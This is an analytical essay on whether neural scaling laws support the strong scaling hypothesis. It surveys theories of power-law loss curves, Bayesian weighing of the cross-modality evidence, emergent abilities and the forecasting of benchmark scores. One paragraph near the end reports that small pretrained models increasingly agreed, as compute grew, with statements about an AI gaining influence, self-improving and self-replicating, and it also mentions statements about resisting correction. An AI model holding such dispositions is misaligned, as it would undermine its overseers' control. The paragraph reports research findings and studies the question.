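Henighan and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain, except for the models trained on images with captions. The model that solved algebra problems, for example, was not trained on photographs. The study therefore showed that one recipe works for several kinds of data, but it did not show one system acquiring all the abilities. Branwen's newsletter comment blurs this distinction because his list of modalities includes "combined", which can only mean the caption models.

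Even those models combined the two kinds of data weakly. Henighan and colleagues found that including a 32×32 picture reduced their best models' loss in predicting its caption by about 8 nats. The average loss per word was about 3.4 nats, so the picture gave the models about as much information as two or three words.

The best evidence in 2020 that one network could combine many abilities came from GPT-3, which could translate, do some arithmetic and write poetry after training on one large collection of text. A proponent can reasonably argue that adding images and video would extend the same process. But text already connects many subjects in a shared set of symbols, while a network that also learns from pixels has to discover how they correspond to the text.

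In 2022 Branwen considered a possible successor to Gato, a single DeepMind network that had learned many different tasks. He expected that a model combining so many tasks would have to memorise a great deal before general abilities became worth learning, and wrote that it "may or may not" generalise remarkably. In a later note he marked the outcome "Unknown", because Google had redirected DeepMind towards a competitor to ChatGPT before anyone built the successor.

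Even if integration works, the conclusion still requires the necessary scale to be achievable. Branwen guessed that GPT-3's prediction error was about twice a person's, though he found few human scores for comparison. He extended the curve, "irresponsibly" by his own account, and estimated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. He expected falling prices to reduce that to about $1 billion by 2038. A model that matched people at predicting text might still not have general capability.

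Proponents also differ on how much they claim for scale. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, held in early 2025, Amodei said that when relatively simple algorithms are trained with more compute and data, "they get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks across the board". This is a weaker claim than saying they become generally capable, since a system could improve at every task and remain far below human level at some of them.

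In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he also credited progress to more than scale alone. Critics had said in turn that models would never master meaning, coherent paragraphs or reasoning. Each time, he said, developers either found another way around the obstacle or discovered that scaling overcame it. Only the cases where scaling overcame the obstacle support the strong scaling hypothesis. The other solutions may involve new ideas, and he mentioned reasoning models and computer-generated training data as likely ways around a shortage of text.

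Sutskever separated the two questions more sharply. In the 2023 interview, he expected next-token prediction to go "really, really far", but thought it quite likely that general AI would take a somewhat different form. When Patel interviewed him again in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said the most fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student who also does well, after only 100 hours of practice, is in his view likely to have the better career.

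## Would similar power laws appear even if the scaling hypothesis were false?

To support a hypothesis, a result must be less likely if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. Fever is weak evidence of malaria because many other illnesses also cause it. Similarly, finding similar power laws in four kinds of data is weak evidence for the scaling hypothesis if neural networks would produce them even if the hypothesis were false.

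Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(curves, if true) / P(curves, if false)

Few people dispute that loss should keep falling in most kinds of data if scale leads to general capability. The disagreement is about how likely the same pattern would be if scale did not. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues noted that there was little theory to explain why the curves were so regular. Researchers have since derived power laws from several ordinary features of data and training, and none of the derivations below assumes that a network understands anything.

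### Dividing the data into smaller regions

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed an explanation six months before the cross-modality study, whose data analysis Kaplan also led. They began with a simpler problem, approximating a smooth function of d variables:

1. Divide the range of inputs into N small cubes with sides of length s. In d dimensions, this takes N = s^(−d) cubes.
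2. Within each cube, replace the function with a flat (linear) approximation. For a smooth function, the error is proportional to s².
3. Common measures of loss grow as the square of a small error, so the loss is proportional to s⁴.
4. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

That is a power law with an exponent of 4/d. Many neural networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that a network uses its parameters much as this method uses cubes.

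For a network, d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task, not the raw number of pixels or words. Photographs of one face under a moving lamp contain thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways. Such data lie on a lower-dimensional surface called a manifold. An intrinsic dimension of 4 gives an exponent of 1, and a dimension of 40 gives 0.1.

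The theory could also explain why the curves continue for so long. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, or about a trillion times as many when d is 40. Even an enormous range of model sizes therefore covers only a small change in width, so smooth improvement across that range is unsurprising.

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan built "teacher" networks with random weights and trained "student" networks to copy their outputs. The students' loss fell as a power law, and the exponent closely matched 4/d as the number of inputs varied from 2 to 19. The teachers computed arbitrary functions, so their outputs had no meaning for the students to learn.

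The theory fit language less well. The exponent of 0.076 for model size implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows the exponent to be larger than 4/d, where d is the dimension, when the data have extra structure. However, Sharma and Kaplan could not say what caused the gap.

### When the exponent does not depend on the data

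*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to the amount of data and identified a case in which the exponent is always about 1. If a developer trains a model of fixed size on far more data than it has parameters, its loss approaches a limit, and the gap to that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, explained why in his Alignment Newsletter. A training set of D examples is a random sample, so what a model learns from it differs from what it would learn from unlimited data. This difference shrinks as 1/√D, like the error in an opinion poll. Errors in opposite directions cancel on average, leaving an effect proportional to the square of the error, or 1/D. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling, and they found exponents close to 1 across different datasets, network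 designs and measures of loss.

Bahri and colleagues contrast variance-limited scaling with resolution-limited scaling, in which the developer increases the resource that limits the model's performance. In the resolution-limited case, the manifold argument applies and the exponent depends on the data. They consider this case closer to how developers train real networks.

In one experiment, they merged the 100 categories of a photograph collection into broader groups. This made the task easier but did not visibly change the exponent, whereas adding random noise to the images changed it considerably. The exponent therefore seems to reflect the structure of the inputs more than the difficulty of the task.

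### Power laws without learned concepts

Deep networks learn their own internal representations of data, such as detectors for edges or grammatical roles. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) studies a random-feature model, which cannot do this but is simple enough to solve with equations. The data pass through a layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only a final linear regression.

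Even if the scaling hypothesis were false, a model's loss could follow a power law because of the statistics of its data. Natural images vary a great deal along a few directions, such as overall brightness, and less along each further one. Suppose the variance along direction i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and a model of size n captures roughly the first n directions. The remaining loss is the sum of the variances along all later directions, which is proportional to n^(−α), so the power law in the data produces one in the loss.

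*Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024) solves the model more generally and concludes that the ability to learn representations is apparently "not essential" for scaling laws. A developer could not tell from the loss curve alone whether a system was forming new concepts.

Power laws do not always appear, though. Maloney and colleagues found none when the data consisted of independent random numbers with no dominant directions. They also found that the loss levels off once the model or the training set becomes larger than the number of underlying factors that generate the data. The 2020 curves therefore show that the structure of images, video and mathematics suits this kind of learning over a wide range of sizes.

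### Many small skills, one smooth curve

Dario Amodei's guess that larger networks learn ever rarer patterns resembles a theory that Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out mathematically. They make three assumptions:

- Prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not.
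- Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first.
- The k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

Suppose an example costs b nats before the network learns the quantum it needs, and a nats afterwards. Once the network has learned n quanta, its loss is a, plus (b − a) times the share of examples that need one of the others. Adding up that share gives

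L = a + constant × n^(−α)

This has the same form as the curve that fitted the 2020 data, a power law plus a constant. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, the loss is also a power law in model size.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, the network saw a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to predict whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. Some puzzles appeared more often in the training data than others. The loss on any one puzzle stayed flat until the network reached a certain size or amount of training, and then it dropped sharply. The average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly as a power law.

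The theory fits the scaling hypothesis in one respect, because it explains how a smooth curve could reflect a network steadily learning new skills. But the curve is the same whatever the quanta are. A network could follow it indefinitely by learning rarer odd-or-even puzzles, without ever learning to reason about an unfamiliar problem.

The evidence from real language models is mixed. Loss on some tokens drops suddenly at a particular model size, as the theory suggests, but on most tokens it falls at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that those tokens depend on several quanta, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives scaling laws for model size,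 data and compute from a similar long tail of patterns.

### Transformers trained on random walks

In the random-feature and quantization models, a power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether a Transformer's loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They generated a graph of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 randomly placed links, then produced sequences by starting at a point and repeatedly stepping to a randomly chosen neighbour. Small two-layer Transformers learned to predict the next point.

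Each point has about 13 neighbours on average, all equally likely to come next. The task therefore amounts to learning which points are linked. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the steps follow a power law, and the data have no obvious smooth manifold.

The loss still fell as a power law plus a constant. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponential curves, which fall quickly and then flatten. The power law's average squared error was about 7 times smaller than the exponential's for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

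They then trained two-layer Transformers on more complex sequences. The simplest were chains in which each token depended only on the one before, with probabilities taken from real text. The next were written by tiny language models, and the most complex were ordinary web text. The table shows the average exponents for runs that all used the same training recipe.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
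|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Chains based on pairs of tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The simplest tasks gave the steepest curves, and the chains based on pairs of tokens gave the cleanest ones, so a steep, regular curve doesn't show that a task requires intelligence. Barkeshli and colleagues calculate that even a program that only counts how often each step occurs would follow a power law on such data, with an exponent of 1. The exponents also depend on the training recipe. A more standard recipe lowered the exponent for model size on web text from 0.50 to 0.35.

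A perfect predictor of the random walks would have learned only a map of 8,192 points. The same architecture, trained on the same objective, can therefore produce the same form of curve without learning anything like general reasoning. Gwern Branwen's argument relies on the variety of human writing and video, so the random walks are not a counterexample to it. But any case for general capability has to rest on what the data contain and what the models can do.

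The experiment was limited to small models, and the fitted values shifted with the range of sizes included in the fit. The random-graph results also needed careful tuning of the training settings, while the language results seemed more robust. Barkeshli and colleagues add that a perfect training method for each model size might remove the power law in model size, because small models often fail to learn things they have the capacity to represent.

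### Is the cause in the data or in the training?

Researchers still disagree about where the power laws in real language models come from. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the mainstream view is that they come from power laws in the data, and a newer view is that they come from general mechanisms of training. The paper proposes that these mechanisms fix the exponents, so changing the data or the architecture only moves the curve up or down.

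*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) identifies a possible mechanism of this type. Transformers use a function called softmax to turn scores into proportions that add up to 1. The study derives an exponent of 1/3 from the difficulty of making those proportions very uneven, without assuming a power law in the data.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the mainstream view in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much more predictable the next token becomes as the preceding text gets longer. They used only these two statistics, with no adjustable constants, to predict how loss falls with more data. The predictions closely matched experiments on children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

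Fixed exponents are hard to reconcile with the differences Barkeshli and colleagues found between datasets, or with the range of exponents in the 2020 study. But neither explanation gives the scaling hypothesis much support. Similar curves show that images, video and text have similar statistics if the cause is in the data, or that researchers trained similar networks in similar ways if the cause is in the training.

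### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the strong scaling hypothesis a 30 per cent chance before seeing the cross-modality results, and thinks similar power laws are 95 per cent likely to appear if it is true. In 1,000 such cases, the hypothesis would be true in 300, and the power laws would appear in 285 of those.

If the curves have a 20 per cent chance of appearing when the hypothesis is false, they appear in 140 of the 700 cases where it is false, as well as the 285 where it is true. The probability that the hypothesis is true, given the curves, is then 285 out of 425, or about 67 per cent. If that chance is 70 per cent, they appear in 490 of the 700 cases, and the probability falls to 285 out of 775, or about 37 per cent.

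The same evidence makes a doubtful hypothesis likely in the first calculation but barely changes its probability in the second. The theories and the random-walk experiments suggest that the chance of seeing similar power laws if the hypothesis were false is nearer 70 per cent than 20. So do the power laws that Hestness and colleagues had found for speech, images and translation in 2017, since they made further power laws less surprising. None of this justifies a figure of 100 per cent, because some kinds of data give no power law and the curves for others could have levelled off early.

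### Four modalities are not four independent tests

Images, video, mathematics and text count as four separate confirmations only if each test could have failed for its own reasons. If the tests were independent, together they would raise the probability from 30 per cent to more than 99 per cent using the 20 per cent figure, or to about 59 per cent using the 70 per cent figure.

The 2020 tests shared an architecture, an objective and largely the same team. All but the text results were also fitted with the same formula, which is fairly flexible because it has three adjustable constants. Compressed images and video frames went through the same type of encoder, which the team had trained on the video collection. If something about Transformers or their training produces power laws, it would have done so in all four modalities, so finding similar laws in all four doesn't show that the scaling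 hypothesis is true.

The data did vary, so the tests were a fair check on whether the curves were specific to text. Results from other groups and other types of network make it more certain that power laws are widespread. But each new setting where they appear, especially one as simple as a random walk, also makes them weaker evidence of general capability.

The best example of misleading agreement is the exponent of about 0.7 that Henighan and colleagues found for the best model size in every kind of data. It implied that ten times the compute called for a model about five times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla study, and found that model size and data should grow equally, an exponent of about 0.5. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*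 (2024), traced much of the gap to the earlier use of small models and a parameter count that left out embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. In their own tiny models, the exponent was 0.74 when they left out embeddings and 0.49 when they counted them. Henighan and colleagues had also left them out. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), instead attributed the gap to the compute used by the last layer, the warm-up period at the start of training and the tuning of the training algorithm. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) only conjectures that careful measurement would give about 0.5 in every domain, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still reports about 0.65 for text. Even so, agreement between modalities did not protect against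 a flaw in the method they shared.

### What the curves did count against

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can reasonably reply that most of these theories came after the 2020 results, so they don't show that anyone could have relied on the curves beforehand. The theories also hold only under certain conditions, and nobody knew whether real data would meet them. Sharma and Kaplan, for example, suggested that data might have a few large dimensions and many very thin ones, like a pancake. Loss would then fall smoothly until the network had to distinguish points across the thin dimensions, and the power law could break down there.

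If performance had stopped improving with scale in images, video or mathematics, that would have been a serious problem for the strong scaling hypothesis. Performance kept improving, which is some evidence for the hypothesis.

How strongly the curves support the strong scaling hypothesis depends on the alternatives. These differ widely, and include the weak scaling hypothesis and the view that deep learning would stall outside language. The next table splits the worked example's 70 per cent chance of seeing the curves if the strong hypothesis is false between these two views. The numbers are again invented, and the overall chance is still 70 per cent.

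| View | Probability before | Chance of the curves | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scaling hypothesis | 30% | 95% | 37% |
| Weak scaling hypothesis | 50% | 90% | 58% |
| Deep learning stalls outside language | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The experiments were informative, since they removed about three-quarters of the probability from the view that deep learning would stall. But each component should also improve with scale if the weak hypothesis is true, so that hypothesis gains about as much probability as the strong one. The odds of the strong hypothesis against the weak one rise only from 0.60 to 0.63.

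## Does lower loss tell us which skills a model will have?

Similar loss curves give little reason to prefer the strong scaling hypothesis to the weak one, so the argument depends on what models can do as their loss falls. A loss curve doesn't show this directly, because a model can lower its average loss by getting better at arithmetic, spelling or recalling birthdays.

### What the average leaves out

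The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), who had run a text-writing bot on successively larger GPT models, developed this objection in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The essay is an unfinished draft, and nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it when it was published. Nostalgebraist accepts most of the case for scaling, including that loss will keep falling and that a near-perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but questions whether models become more capable quickly enough, as their loss falls, for scaling to matter in practice.

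Forecasts of loss are very useful if a noticeable gain in ability takes ten times the compute, but useless if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times, even if the rest of the argument is right. Most of the important abilities might depend on a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to detect it. Gwern Branwen argued that the last bits are the most valuable, but if so, models may gain the most valuable abilities last.

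In 2021 the main evidence on speed was that GPT-3 seemed much more capable than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had measured the difference properly. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by putting instructions or solved examples in its prompt. Scores on such tests depend on both whether the model recognises the task and whether it can do it, and larger models improve at both. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a network one five-hundredth the size that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Either the prompts had failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or its extra size had added little.

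Henighan and colleagues asked models of different sizes about the first and second presidents, but the results of such a test depend heavily on the prompt. When nostalgebraist instead gave models a list of presidents and their dates and checked how highly each model ranked the next name, small GPT-2 models often had the right name among their ten most likely guesses. A test that counted only the top guess would have missed that these models knew something about the order.

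The essay also gives a reason to expect gradual progress. Because loss is logarithmic, raising the probability of a true token from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent lowers it by only 0.02. As a model grows, it therefore reduces its loss most by improving its worst predictions, and it should become passable at nearly everything before it excels at anything. nostalgebraist expected later models to be more reliable than GPT-2 but not "smart" in any new way.

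That forecast was wrong. Before publishing the draft, nostalgebraist added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some scores had risen suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. But the objection about speed still holds, because optimists and pessimists were looking at the same loss curve and it didn't show which of them was right.

### How smooth gains can look like jumps

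Steady improvement can produce what looks like a sudden new skill. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake makes it fail the task. Its chance of success is then its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Loss on each step (nats) | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
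| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

If a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right, a tester with 100 such problems would probably see no successes at 50 per cent accuracy per step and about three at 70 per cent. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from 35 to 90 per cent. If L is the loss on each step, the chance of solving a problem is e^(−10L), so each time L halves, that chance becomes its square root. Starting from 0.1 per cent, four successive halvings raise it to about 3, 18, 42 and 65 per cent.

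A pass mark can make the change even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. If a test records only whether the score is above a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size.

Such effects were central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, a definition that *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation and coding among the examples. Models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and far above chance beyond that size.

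In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, but allowed that some jumps might be real.

Later evidence supports a position between the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports several continuous measures jumping together in small Transformers.

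The dispute was partly about which measure to use, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly gets little from a model that usually manages seven, so the score that rises abruptly is a fair measure of usefulness. The score that rises smoothly is better for forecasting, but only if the forecaster has identified the steps and can measure progress on them before the overall score begins to rise.

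### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests look like an easy case for forecasting, because each question has one step and a known answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why even these scores are hard to predict, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks. For every question, they followed the calculation that leads from loss to a mark:

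1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the answers on offer, so that the options add up to 1.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

At each stage, the researchers measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions at the start, but for only about 40 per cent after the third step. The final marks correlated with compute even less. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

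Lower loss on the correct answer does not guarantee that a model will choose it, because the choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong answers 0.2. It gets the question right. If a larger model gives the correct answer 0.45 but one of the wrong answers 0.5, its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast whether a model will answer correctly, a researcher also has to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change.

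Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute. This makes sense if larger models get better at recognising plausible answers, including wrong ones. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. This variation doesn't simply cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes whether the model is marked correct only if one of them was nearly as probable as the right answer.

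This also limits how much continuous measures, the remedy proposed in the emergence dispute, can help. The Brier score, the squared error in the model's probabilities, is continuous, but switching to it barely improved the forecasts. A smooth measure is still hard to forecast if it depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers.

Some of the unpredictability also comes from the format of the test questions. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared several formats for MMLU, a test of 57 subjects. Scale explained 28 per cent of the variation in loss on the answers when they scored only the letter of the model's choice, and 61 per cent when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. The best accuracy was nearly the same in both formats (82.0 and 81.3 per cent). With a suitable format, the loss on the answers also predicted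 accuracy for models from other developers.

### Averages over many tasks

Two studies with nearly opposite titles drew on the same set of models. For *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 language models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They found that the average error rate on 17 tasks followed a simple function of the loss L:

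error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants, and the error falls towards a floor as the loss falls. The researchers fitted the curve to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used it to forecast the results of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Training those larger models took 20 times as much compute as all the runs used for the forecast combined. The next table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the actual error rate.

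| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average across tasks was very predictable, but forecasts for individual tasks were often far off. If a model's true error rate is 30 per cent, a forecast that misses by 80 per cent would be either 54 per cent or 6 per cent. Forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low when researchers average over tasks, so the average helps in comparing two ways of training a model but not in predicting whether the model will manage a particular job.

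Even predicting the average accurately required including a fairly large model in the fit. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the prediction error for RedPajama from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent, so the near-perfect result was probably partly luck.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed these results task by task in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39 per cent) of the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested the models. On the other 28, as loss improved, scores variously fell, rose and then fell, moved erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low before rising suddenly.

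The 39 per cent figure is specific to this set of tasks and models. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks because a model with only 154 million parameters could beat chance on each by at least ten percentage points. Many of the remaining tasks were probably too hard for models of this size, and scores close to chance are mostly noise. Lourie and colleagues also looked for a close fit to one simple family of curves, so a task that failed their test might still follow a more complicated curve. But noisy scores near chance also make it hard to forecast any skill that current models have barely begun to learn.

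They also found that the trend for a single task can depend on details of the experiment. They compared results on ten tasks with those from a separate study that used some of the same training data, and three tasks showed clearly different trends in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores improved cleanly in one study but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer options.

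### Forecasts from compute and from other tests

Researchers have since forecast individual benchmarks more successfully. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether and predicted accuracy directly from training compute. In experiments at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and kept the mixture of data and the training method fixed. They fitted this formula to twelve benchmarks:

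−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. With four options, 62.5 per cent correct becomes 0.5. If extra compute halves −ln Q, the rescaled accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.71, or 78 per cent correct.

The ten-step example gives a formula of the same kind. In that example, −ln of the success rate is ten times the loss on each step, so if that loss follows a power law that falls towards zero, −ln of the success rate does too. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why their formula fits, and real benchmarks mix questions of very different kinds.

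They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts missed by two percentage points on average, by half a point on SciQ (science questions) and by 5.6 points on GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems). Forecasting the loss on the answers first, and then the accuracy from that loss, gave about three times the relative error, because mistakes in the first forecast carried over into the second.

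This is good evidence that accuracy on familiar tests can rise predictably, but it has limits. A factor of 6.7 is small compared with the roughly 70-fold increases between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. The fits excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance because those results were too noisy, so the method could not predict when a model would begin to learn a task. OpenAI had earlier forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models with about a thousandth of its compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved.

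In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then looked for a few combined scores that would account for most of the differences between models. Three explained about 97 per cent of the variation, and one of these, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 per cent. Within each family, this general score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

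Forecasts based on the combined scores were more accurate than those based on compute because model families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted S-shaped curves to weaker models and forecast the accuracy of stronger ones. For two-digit multiplication, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 35 percentage points with compute and 10 with the combined scores. For unscrambling words, it was 11 points with compute and 6 with the combined scores.

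The apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. Five models spread over a huge range of sizes are too few to distinguish a steep curve from a sudden jump, but dozens of models fill in the sizes between. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before many of the models they later tested existed. The formulas held for 20 newer models collected by September, including one with 405 billion parameters.

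The general score is also some evidence for the skill claim, because it means that models that improve on one familiar test tend to improve on most others. Proponents of scaling would expect this if prediction builds broad ability. But similar training data could also make the scores rise together, and the scores cover only the kinds of skill that benchmark designers thought to test.

The method forecasts one skill from other skills, not from loss. To place a model on the scale, researchers need the trained model or at least others from its family. They also need some models that already do slightly better than chance at the target task, because they cannot fit a curve if every model scores at chance.

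### Gaps that close and gaps that persist

Even when total loss falls smoothly, some parts of it fall faster than others. Held and colleagues measured this by training 255 language models, 85 on each of three datasets, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. They compared the error on one kind of text with the error on a reference kind:

E₁ / E₀ = γ × C^Δ

The constant γ reflects the starting gap, and Δ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. The gap narrows as compute C grows if Δ is negative, and widens if Δ is positive. If Δ is zero, both kinds of text improve at the same rate, so the relative gap never closes.

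Scale mostly narrowed the gaps between academic subjects. On one dataset, the loss on science and engineering questions in MMLU fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute increased, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61, nearly closing the gap. On another dataset, the humanities gap shrank only from 21 to 12 per cent. Held and colleagues note that web pages contain little sound legal and philosophical writing.

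Models improved on every variety of English tested as compute grew, but not at the same rate. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap between American and Canadian English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The gap between American and Singaporean English hardly changed, and the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened by 0.3 to 0.9 points. On one dataset, models with less compute did worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English, but the order reversed as compute grew, so a comparison at a single size would have been misleading.

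Across ten varieties of English, models improved faster with scale on those that had more speakers online when researchers collected the texts. The correlation was above 0.8 for each dataset. Ten varieties is a small sample, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the explanation that scale helps most with what the training data contains.

Held and colleagues also measured how readily models agreed with statements describing risky behaviour by an AI. Agreement rose with compute for statements about gaining influence, self-improvement and self-replication, but stayed flat or fell for statements about scheming or resisting correction. These models were small and had only been pretrained, so the result is weak evidence of how finished AI products behave. It does show that as loss falls, agreement with some kinds of statement can rise while agreement with others falls.

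### How training data changes the relation

If the data determines which skills a given loss brings, a forecast made with one dataset may fail with another. Researchers have studied this by comparing losses with each other, which avoids the noise in test scores. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, ranging from educational web pages to computer code. They found that a model's loss on one kind of data predicts its loss on another:

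L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, E₀ and E₁ are the levels they approach, and K and κ are fitted constants. When κ is 1, halving the reducible part of one loss halves the reducible part of the other. A similar formula compares models of the same size trained on different datasets, and its fitted curves predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times the compute of any model in the fit.

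Lower loss on one kind of data brought less improvement on another when the two differed a lot. For models trained on web text with little or no code, further reductions in loss on web text lowered their loss on code by less and less. Their loss on code was also levelling off well above what training on code would have achieved. A developer could therefore scale up such a model indefinitely and still find it poor at programming, because its training data contains too little code.

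Krajewski and colleagues saw the same effect in test scores. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, general-knowledge scores still followed their formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

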